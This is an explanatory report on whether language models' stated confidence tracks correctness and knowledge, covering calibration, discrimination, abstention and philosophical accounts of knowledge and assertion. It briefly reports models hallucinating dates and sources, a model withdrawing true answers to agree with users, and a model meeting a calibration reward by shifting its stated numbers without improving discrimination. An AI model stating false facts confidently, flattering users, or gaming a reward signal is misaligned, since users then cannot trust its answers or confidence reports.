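# Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks what it knows, and what knowing requires of an AI system

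## How stated confidence, correctness and knowledge differ

An answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can include a statement of how sure the model is, such as "I am 90% sure", "probably" or "I don't know". This report calls such statements the model's stated confidence, and many papers call them verbal or verbalized confidence. Readers use them to decide whether to check an answer, often because they have no other way to judge it. Research on whether stated confidence deserves that trust draws on statistics, where researchers have for decades compared forecasters' probabilities with outcomes, and on epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowing something requires.

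### One question about a birthplace

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, "In what city was Joseph Urban born?" The model answered Zara, in Austria-Hungary, and gave the answer a confidence of 0.98. Urban was born in Vienna.

The same model answered the same question twenty more times. Seven answers named Vienna, three Ljubljana and two Budapest, and most of the others each named a different town. None repeated the earlier answer, Zara. The model stated a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99 for nearly every city, whether or not it was correct.

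There are four separate things here. The first is the answer, Zara, which is wrong. The second is the probability the model gave that answer while producing it, which was presumably low, since Zara never came up again in twenty tries. The third is the confidence the model stated, 0.98. The fourth is whether the model knows where Urban came from, which is hard to settle. Vienna is its most frequent answer by a wide margin, so something in the model seems to connect him with the city. Yet about two times in three it names another place or none. Most people would hesitate to call that either knowledge or plain ignorance.

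### How a model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce the answer "Zara" one time and "Vienna" the next.

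Token probability is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of the letter "C". For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probability is the only confidence signal built into a model. People have to ask for the other signals or interpret them.

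A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a particular string, which can differ from its confidence in a fact because several strings can express the same fact. The answer key for the Urban question accepts "Vienna", "Wien" and "Vienna, Austria", so a model could be certain of the city and still split its probability among the three. The probability also depends on the text before the answer, so it is defined only for a given prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

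A model generates its stated confidence as text. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) to distinguish this from the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConfTuner* that a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens. To produce the number, the model computes a probability for each candidate, such as "80" or "95", and one of them goes into the text. In the Urban case, the model wrote the 0.98 this way. The tokens spelling Zara had a separate probability, and nothing in the procedure forces the two figures to agree.

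Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a hybrid method. The model first answers a question, and the researcher then asks it separately whether that answer is true. The researcher uses the token probability of "true" relative to "false" as the measure of confidence.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, come close to saying that a model's stated confidence is uninformative. When someone asks a model how confident it is, they write, "the answer is more text"; the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right. (All three have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio, and they argue in the paper for a rival kind of system.) Their argument has some merit, because models get most of their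 training by predicting the next word of existing documents, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that those documents carry no labels marking statements as true or false.

The fact that a model states its confidence as text doesn't settle how it produced that confidence or whether it is informative. A weather forecaster's "70%" is also only words, but it is worth hearing because of the process that selected it. When a model selects a number, its computation uses the question, the answer and the intermediate results its layers have built from them, so the number could carry a good deal of information about whether the answer is right. It could equally be a habit of style, with the model writing 0.95 because that is what a confident answer tends to look like. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways the number could be informative. It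 might simply reflect the token probabilities, or it might reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single wrong answer given with 0.98 confidence, such as Zara, does not by itself show bad calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about two in a hundred answers wrong at that level.

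The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), or calibration error for short. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Zero is perfect.

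Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model whose confidence carries no information about correctness scores 0.5, and one whose confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly scores 1.

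Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every answer. Model B's is 99% on each right answer and 90% on each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated on the 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Stated on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers given if it stays silent below 95% | none | 70, all right |

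All of Model A's answers fall in one group, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its calibration error is 0. Model B's answers fall in two groups. Every answer in the 99% group is right, a gap of 0.01, and every answer in the 90% group is wrong, a gap of 0.90. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. (Calibration error depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. Putting the 90% and 99% answers together gives 0.263.) AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, while Model B always gives the right answer higher confidence.

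Model A's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user judge any particular answer, since the model gives the same 70% to answers it knows well and to wild guesses. Model B's confidence does separate the two, but its numbers are misleading if taken literally. A reader who sees thirty answers marked 90% would expect about three to be wrong, but all thirty are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use a very similar case to argue that both properties matter. Poor calibration leads users to misread the score, and without discrimination the score can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

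Model B's fault is less serious than Model A's because it is easy to repair. Anyone with a set of questions with known answers can discover that Model B is wrong whenever it states 90% confidence, and relabel its scores accordingly. Its calibration error then drops to zero and its AUROC stays at 1. Relabelling doesn't help Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Their stated confidence had calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.27, and a relabelling that kept the order of the scores cut these to between 0.005 and 0.032. AUROC, which depends only on the order, was between 0.53 and 0.60, so the relabelled scores were close to perfectly calibrated but only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

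Real models can drift towards A under training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted probability among a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Low calibration error, without a measure of discrimination, is therefore weak evidence that a model can spot its own mistakes.

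AUROC also has a weakness. Servajean and Servajean note that a model's skill at a task limits how much information it has for judging its own answers. A model with a higher AUROC than another may therefore just be better at the task.

Abstention means declining to answer, typically by saying "I don't know". Discrimination lets a model abstain selectively. If each model abstains whenever its confidence is below 95%, Model B answers 70 questions, all correctly, and skips the 30 it would have got wrong, while Model A answers none. If the threshold is lowered to 70%, Model A answers every question, including the 30 it gets wrong. No threshold makes Model A answer some questions and skip others.

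A model told to answer only if it knows may still give a false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. False answers presented as if true are called hallucinations.

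Abstaining does not prove that a model knows what it doesn't know. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that says "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. A model with a fixed rule against giving out birthdays would rightly abstain when asked for Kalai's, but it would also abstain needlessly when asked for Einstein's. In this report, abstention is honest only if the model abstains because of some internal state that tracks its not knowing.

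### From correctness to knowledge

Calibration error and AUROC both compare confidence with correctness, which is an imperfect stand-in for knowledge. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and a lucky guess is scored like any other right answer. Some of Model B's 70 right answers could be lucky guesses. Low confidence, in turn, does not always mean ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty that comes from the question, for instance when it is ambiguous. One of the twenty answers about Joseph Urban included a warning that several notable people might share the name.

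The first of three remaining questions is what a language model would need, beyond producing the right answer, to know something. Answering it requires mostly philosophical argument, because counting right answers in an experiment doesn't establish which of them are knowledge. Measurements inside models matter too, since on some accounts, whether an answer is knowledge depends on how the model produced it.

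Behavioural tests compare a model's stated confidence with its right and wrong answers over thousands of questions. They cannot show whether the stated confidence matches the model's internal signals, which can differ from it. If Model A's internal signals perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, its constant 70% would still be calibrated but would misreport those signals. Liu and colleagues call agreement with the internal signals *faithful* calibration, to distinguish it from agreement with the facts. They estimate the internal confidence from how consistent repeated answers are. For Zara, this estimate was 0.15, while the stated confidence was 0.98. Researchers can also examine or alter a model's internal activity directly. Observing deployed systems helps answer the more practical question of what confidence reaches users and how they interpret it.

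A final question is whether a model needs a separate component that registers what it does and does not know in order to abstain honestly. Vandeventer and colleagues hold that a language model has no natural way to abstain, because its training teaches it to continue text. As a claim about behaviour, this is hard to maintain for models with further training, since OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Those abstentions may still not have been honest in the sense above. Human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second evaluation, separate from the process that produced the answer, and Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not make one unless they are designed or prompted to. The claim that honest abstention requires a separate component is partly philosophical, and the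 evidence that could count against it comes from measurements inside models and from experiments that reward a model for abstaining at the right times.

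## What a language model would need in order to know something

Llama 3.1 8B gave twenty further answers about Joseph Urban's birthplace, and seven were right. Whether the model knew the answer those seven times depends on what knowing requires, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last revised January 2026), no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists doubt that one is possible. The rival accounts are still useful because they disagree about fairly specific conditions, some of which we can check against a single answer. The example here is one of the seven right answers, "Vienna", which the model gave with high stated confidence, as it did nearly every other city it named.

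### Truth, belief and justification

On the best-known account, a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

The truth condition is easy to meet. Urban came from Vienna, so the answer is true. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that language models don't meet this condition, because they have no direct grounding in reality and don't evaluate whether their output is true. This seems to confuse truth with justification. Whether a proposition is true doesn't depend on whether the model evaluates it, just as a coin that nobody looks at has still landed heads or tails. Poor contact with reality would be a reason to doubt the model's justification.

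Belief, on this account, means outright belief, which requires being sure or having settled the question. Thinking that the home team will probably win isn't enough. Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that only creatures with mental states can believe anything, that machines have none, and that attributing human-like knowledge to a model is therefore a category mistake. The Vienna answer also has a simpler problem, whether or not machines have minds. Someone who named Vienna on Monday, Ljubljana on Tuesday and Budapest on Wednesday, sounding sure each time, would not have settled where Urban was born.

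The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. If William is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he didn't know it would. Epistemologists disagree about what justification consists in. Internalists hold that it depends only on the subject's own states, such as their evidence. A model can give reasons when asked, but Krzanowski and Lipińska object that these reasons only describe how an answer came about and don't establish that it is correct. This objection doesn't show that the model lacks justification, because a belief can be justified even if the believer can't defend it successfully. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to say why. Whether a model has evidence in the internalist sense again depends on whether it has mental states.

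Meeting all three conditions isn't enough for knowledge, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is justified but true only by luck, and nearly all epistemologists agree that it isn't knowledge.

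A similar case could arise with a model. Suppose Llama has learned that Austrian architects of Urban's generation usually came from Vienna, and says on that basis that Urban did too, though it has retained nothing about Urban himself. The answer is true and the basis is reasonable, but Llama would have given the same answer if Urban had come from Graz. The wording of the answer would not show whether Llama had recalled the fact or guessed it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking inside the model for different mechanisms behind recall and guessing.

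### Reliability, safety and competence

Reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to give reasons for the belief or explain the process, so a model can in principle meet the condition. Krzanowski and Lipińska concede that reliabilism makes it possible to attribute knowledge to animals and machines.

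It is hard to say which process produced the Vienna answer. We could describe it as Llama answering this particular question, which it gets right only seven times in twenty. We could also describe it as Llama naming the birthplaces of famous people, where it may do much better, or as Llama answering factual questions in general, where it will have some other success rate. This is the generality problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the objections to reliabilism. For a model we can at least measure each of these rates, which is seldom possible for a person. The narrowest description seems the most sensible here. If we used a rate averaged over many questions, we would credit the model with knowing Urban's birthplace because of its answers about Mozart's.

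Another way to exclude luck is to require that a belief be safe, meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* retells a case of Goldman's that shows why this requirement is appealing. Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real barn. He believes, correctly and with good reason, that he is looking at a barn. But he would have believed the same in front of any of the facades, so it seems wrong to say that he knows.

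The Vienna answer is like Henry's belief about the barn, because with a slightly different random draw the model would have answered Ljubljana or Budapest just as confidently. Asked for the capital of Austria, the same model would presumably answer "Vienna" nearly every time, and that answer may well be safe.

Virtue accounts define knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities or character. For Ernest Sosa, a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, much as an arrow can hit the target because of the archer's skill. Linda Zagzebski also requires the belief to come from an act of intellectual virtue, which aims at the truth and reaches it for that reason. Fierro and colleagues retell her example of a conscientious judge who is misled by fabricated evidence and finds the wrong man guilty. Someone then secretly swaps the accused for the real killer, so the judge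 sentences the right man, but not because of the judge's virtue.

A language model plausibly has competences in Sosa's sense. It gets the capital of Austria right because training on a great deal of text that states the fact gave it that ability. Whether a model aims at the truth is more doubtful, since most of its training rewards predicting text whether or not it is true. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an argument that later training changes this. According to the argument, when people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, which gives those states the function of representing the world. That function would be a kind of aim, though still some way from Zagzebski's motive. As for Urban, something the model learned presumably makes Vienna its most probable answer, so the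 seven right answers are due partly to competence and partly to chance.

Timothy Williamson denies that knowledge can be analyzed into components, so his view gives no list of conditions to check a model against. He treats knowledge as basic and explains belief through it, so that believing a tree is a sequoia is roughly acting as if one knew it was. Fierro and colleagues translate this view into the requirement that a proposition be in the model's "knowledge bank", and note that on the most extreme reading a model knows whatever it outputs. Llama would then know that Urban was born in Zara, which is false. That can't be what Williamson means, since he holds that people know only truths. A fairer application would grant that models often treat a proposition as known, for instance by using it as a premise, and would leave open whether a mental state of knowing underlies this.

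### Whether a model believes its answers

On most of these accounts, a model can know something only if it believes it. Millière and Buckner survey positions ranging from the view that ascribing beliefs to a model is an anthropomorphic error, through the view that it is a useful fiction, to the realist view that models really do have beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who are realists, argue that people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, that models plainly do answer questions, and that answering requires beliefs and intentions.

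Sceptics often argue from the fact that models learn by predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument is open to this objection where they describe a model's output as statistical correlation and conclude that the model has no beliefs. But Cappelen and Dever's argument also needs more support, because a pocket calculator answers questions, in a sense, and few people think it has beliefs.

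To make the question testable, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like if it tracks the truth (accuracy), is logically consistent with other such states (coherence), can be read by the same method in different domains (uniformity), and guides what the model outputs (use). They judge that current methods of measuring beliefs in models don't meet this standard. One such method is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property such as truth from the model's internal activity. They found that popular probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth, so their failure is stronger evidence against the probes than against models having beliefs.

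Another test is whether a model's confidence responds to evidence as a belief should. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that confidence and accuracy were high when a model received evidence that fitted the question, and that confidence was low when the evidence was irrelevant. A believer should respond this way, but so would a system that had only learned which kinds of passage tend to come before confident answers, and the result doesn't show which of these the model is.

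The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul avoid much of this dispute in *From task structures to world models* (2023). They start by granting language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and then compare it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. On their account, the two differ in how far instrumental knowledge incorporates structured world models. Building on this work, Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as an internal representation that preserves the relations among things in the system's environment and that the system relies on in its behaviour. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models could recover worldly knowledge by degrees, and that how much they recover depends on a tradeoff between world models and the demands of the task.

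Some evidence suggests that a language model can acquire a world model in the minimal sense. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to flip a square, the model's next move was legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model had learned more a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, than a single consistent picture of the game. Whether models trained on ordinary text have anything comparable for the real world is more controversial.

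To apply an ability account to single answers, we have to say what takes the place of belief and what counts as success. An obvious proposal is that a model believes something, in a reduced sense, if it has a stored state that disposes it to give the answer and to use it in other tasks. The model knows it if that state leads to correct performance reliably enough. Neither condition requires consciousness or a feeling of being sure. A model that can name Austria's capital, plan a train journey to it and correct someone who thinks it is Salzburg would know the capital. On this proposal, Llama doesn't know where Urban was born, because it can't reliably give the correct answer.

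These verdicts seem right, and they rest on observable facts. The generality problem remains, since someone has to choose the tasks over which to measure reliability. Critics can also object that the account describes something other than knowledge. Krzanowski and Lipińska prefer a separate word, "knowledgeS", for what models produce, so that nobody confuses it with human knowledge. The disagreement is only partly about vocabulary, because a reader who hears that a model "knows" something will usually take that as a reason to believe it.

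### Whether the safety condition rules out knowledge in models

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Duncan Pritchard (2026) grants that systems such as chatbots are reliable, in the sense that they give accurate answers with high probability, but argues that trusting them is not a route to knowledge. He argues that trusting a source means relying on it, and that relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome could not easily fail to occur. High probability doesn't guarantee this. For example, nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Under the safety condition, which Pritchard has long defended, a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. So if generative AI could easily give false answers, a belief that rests only on its output is not knowledge.

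Several kinds of evidence support that last condition. Generative AI invents facts and even sources. Systems that describe images can make serious errors after a change in the pixels that no person would notice. And when a user points out a falsehood, the system usually withdraws it at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign of indifference to the truth, since a system that was merely confused wouldn't concede so readily and a deceiver would insist on the falsehood.

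The retractions are the weakest evidence here. A model that has learned to agree with users would withdraw a true answer as quickly as a false one, so a retraction is little guide to the model's state when it answered. The fabrications are much better evidence, but they show that models are unsafe on some questions, and models could still be safe on others.

Pritchard's conclusion is also about users. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI by checking its output, and denies only that trust alone is enough. He argues separately that the model doesn't understand the language it uses, so it can't believe what it presents as true, and is in this respect more like a thermometer than a liar. If he is right about this, the model has no beliefs that could be safe or unsafe, so safety is irrelevant to what it knows.

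If he is wrong, we have to apply the safety condition to the model's own beliefs, and the result can differ from the user's. Someone who trusts a chatbot about everything follows the method "believe what the chatbot tells me", which easily leads to false beliefs. The process by which the model arrives at "Vienna" as the capital of Austria is much narrower and could hardly produce a different answer. So the model could know the capital while the user doesn't. A defender of the user might say that the user's method is "believe what the chatbot tells me about capitals", in which case the user knows too. This is the generality problem again. Under either description of the user's method, the argument doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

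Another argument from safety against model knowledge, which Pritchard doesn't use, is based on the random selection of answers. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.99 and a wrong one with probability 0.01, and the software draws the answer at random, every answer is the result of a lottery, and a different draw could have produced a falsehood. But the operator can remove the lottery by making the software always pick the most probable token. It would be odd if changing that setting gave a model the knowledge that Vienna is the capital of Austria, since the change leaves everything it has learned untouched. It makes more sense to say that the setting affects how safe the answer is for the reader, and that the model's knowledge, if it has any, lies in what training stored. This doesn't defend the answer about Urban against the objection, because the wrong cities together came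 up more often than the right one. Rewording the question, as some behavioural tests do, would further check how easily the model could have gone wrong.

### Five definitions applied to a platypus

Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions of knowledge into conditions testable on a model, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with each. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5. In the table, "agree" covers 4 and 5, and "disagree" covers 1 and 2.

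| Definition, and the philosopher it comes from | A model knows that p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, and nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, and the model believes p with a justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
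| Basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p only out of truthfulness | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction (J. L. Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about relevant things that follow from p | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

They illustrated the definitions by asking whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, and that they have hair or fur, as mammals do. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition. It does know under the justification definition, because when prompted to explain step by step, it gave correct facts about mammals and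 platypuses and noted that platypuses lack some typical features. It also knows this under the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

The contradiction is less serious than it looks. "Do mammals lay eggs?" asks what mammals are generally like, and a biology teacher might well answer "no" without forgetting the platypus. The true-belief definition also requires believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, which hardly anyone does, so people would routinely fail it. The survey left this requirement out for brevity, so its percentages for true belief apply to a simpler definition that is easier to meet. Still, the example shows that "the model knows p" can be true on one reasonable definition and false on another, even when everyone agrees about the model's behaviour.

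The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Most people in both groups accepted that non-human entities can know things. The two groups differed more over language models. Of the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the time did not know anything and 11% said that they did. Computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%, a difference of roughly one person in a group of about 38. The share saying yes rose to 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists when the question was whether language models could know things in theory.

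These answers date from 2024, well before current models, so they are poor evidence of what either group thinks today but better evidence of what the disagreement is about. A respondent who thinks models can't have beliefs would have no reason to change their mind just because later models get more answers right.

### Degrees of belief

The discussion so far concerns outright belief. Stated confidence comes in degrees, as does credence, which is philosophers' term for a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. When researchers write that a model is 70% confident of something, they seem to be attributing a credence to it. Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about this practice in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

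Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is confident. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, few of which are about which word comes next, so "the model is 70% confident" is not just shorthand for a token probability. Several researchers also say that they want models to be honest as well as calibrated, and warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if there is a further fact about how confident the model really is.

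The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. A model can navigate a simulated environment using text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Graded beliefs about the environment would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can also use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street argue that this doesn't settle the matter either, because the states the probes detect might not be beliefs (desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions), and if they are beliefs, they might not come in degrees.

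Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. A model's stated confidence comes from a random draw, so the model could have given a different number. Repeating the question and counting the answers helps, but the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If a model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.75 and "Ljubljana" 0.25 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.10 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at temperature 2. The user chooses the temperature, so it can't be part of what the model believes. Keeling and Street think users can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and drawing from the full range of tokens. However, they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect a credence.

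With token probabilities, the problem is getting from words to propositions. One could ask the model "Was Urban born in Vienna?" and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence, but that ignores "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative words isn't enough either, since some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". A better attempt is

credence = P(affirmative words) ÷ [P(affirmative words) + P(negative words)]

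This formula leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which are also good answers to the question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them, because "probably" both expresses a degree of confidence and has its own probability. The result of any such formula also depends on the prompt, because token probabilities do.

Keeling and Street overstate the objection from randomness. A thermometer with some random error still measures temperature, and people's reported confidence also varies a little each time. If a model's stated confidence varied slightly around a figure that tracked its credence, the variation would hardly matter. The more serious objection is that nobody had shown a mechanism connecting stated confidence to anything credence-like inside the model. Experiments on models' internal activity could fill that empirical gap.

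### Knowing without confidence, and confidence without knowing

Even if such experiments succeeded and a model's stated confidence matched its credences perfectly, that confidence might still not track what the model knows.

Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. The quizmaster asks when Queen Elizabeth died. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he correctly answers 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he evidently learned it once and never forgot it, even though he doesn't believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is evidence that many ordinary speakers react to the case as Radford did. Philosophers are more divided. Some reply that Albert does tacitly believe the date, and others that he is too unsure to count as knowing it. On the first reply, he still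 knows the date without being confident of it, and without knowing that he knows it.

A model could easily be in Albert's position. If it answered nine out of ten history questions correctly but stated a confidence of 30% in each answer, we would naturally say that it knows a fair amount of history but is bad at recognising this. Reliabilism and the ability account both support this description, since neither requires the knower to feel sure. A reader who discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would lose many answers that the model knew.

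In the opposite case, someone who holds a ticket in a national lottery can be almost certain, just from the odds, that it will lose. Pritchard argues that even if it does lose, the holder didn't know this, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. If a friend tore up your ticket before the results were out because it was surely a loser, you would naturally complain that they didn't know that. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. The difference can't be that the reader is more likely to be right. Suppose the chance of winning is one in ten million, and the same newspaper misprints one football score in a hundred thousand. Someone who reads a score there should be slightly less confident of it than the ticket holder is of losing, yet only the reader knows.

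Language models are probably often in the ticket holder's position. If someone asks whether an obscure chemist won a Nobel Prize, a model that has never come across the name can answer "no" with 99.9% confidence, because hardly any chemists win one. Over thousands of such questions, this confidence could be perfectly calibrated. The model would still know nothing about the chemist, and it would answer "no" just as confidently for the rare one who did win.

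This matters for anyone who wants a model to say "I know" only when it does. Some philosophers hold that one should assert only what one knows, which would require this of a model. No confidence threshold would work. A model that claimed knowledge whenever its confidence passed 99% would claim it about the chemist, and under the same rule a model in Albert's position would never claim it.

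## Whether a model's statements are assertions, and what standard they must meet

Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic, is also the best-known defender of the rule that one should assert only what one knows. To assert something is to claim that it is true. Someone who looks out of a window and tells a friend "it is raining" is asserting that it is, but someone who says "if it is raining, take an umbrella" is not, so whether an utterance is an assertion depends on what the speaker is doing with it. If chatbots make assertions, a model that doesn't know where Joseph Urban was born breaks Williamson's rule by answering "Vienna" without hedging, even though the answer is true. If they don't, it is less clear what, if anything, the model has done wrong.

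### The knowledge norm

Williamson thinks this rule makes assertion what it is, much as the rules of chess do for chess. People can still break it, and he compares someone who asserts without knowing to someone who gives an order without authority.

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from how people talk, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects it. If someone tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, you can ask "How do you know?", and they can't reasonably reply that they never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" is sharper still. A speaker who can't meet the challenge often weakens the claim to "I think so" or "probably".

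Another piece of evidence is that it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that their lottery ticket has lost before you have heard the result. Williamson's explanation is that you don't know that it has lost.

G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd. Both halves could be true, since dogs could bark without my knowing it. But if asserting that dogs bark represents me as knowing it, the second half of the sentence denies what the first half conveyed. "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" is absurd for much the same reason, because knowing something normally involves believing it.

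### Rivals and objections

Under a truth norm, an assertion only has to be true. Matthew Weiner defends this norm with predictions, which often seem acceptable even though the speaker doesn't know they will come true. Lotteries are a problem for the norm, because telling someone "your ticket has lost" based only on the odds sounds wrong, even though it is almost certainly true. Weiner has to explain this with general principles of conversation instead.

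Under a belief norm, speakers should assert only what they believe. This gives a simple explanation of why "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" sounds odd. It is less good at explaining why it seems wrong to assert that your lottery ticket will lose, since many people sincerely believe theirs will.

Under Jennifer Lackey's norm, it must be reasonable for speakers to believe what they assert, whether or not they do believe it. She has in mind people who appreciate strong evidence but can't bring themselves to accept its conclusion. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and crossed it safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. On Lackey's view, this person may tell others that the skywalk is safe. It seems to me that we would want them to say so, but the knowledge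 norm has trouble allowing it if knowing requires believing.

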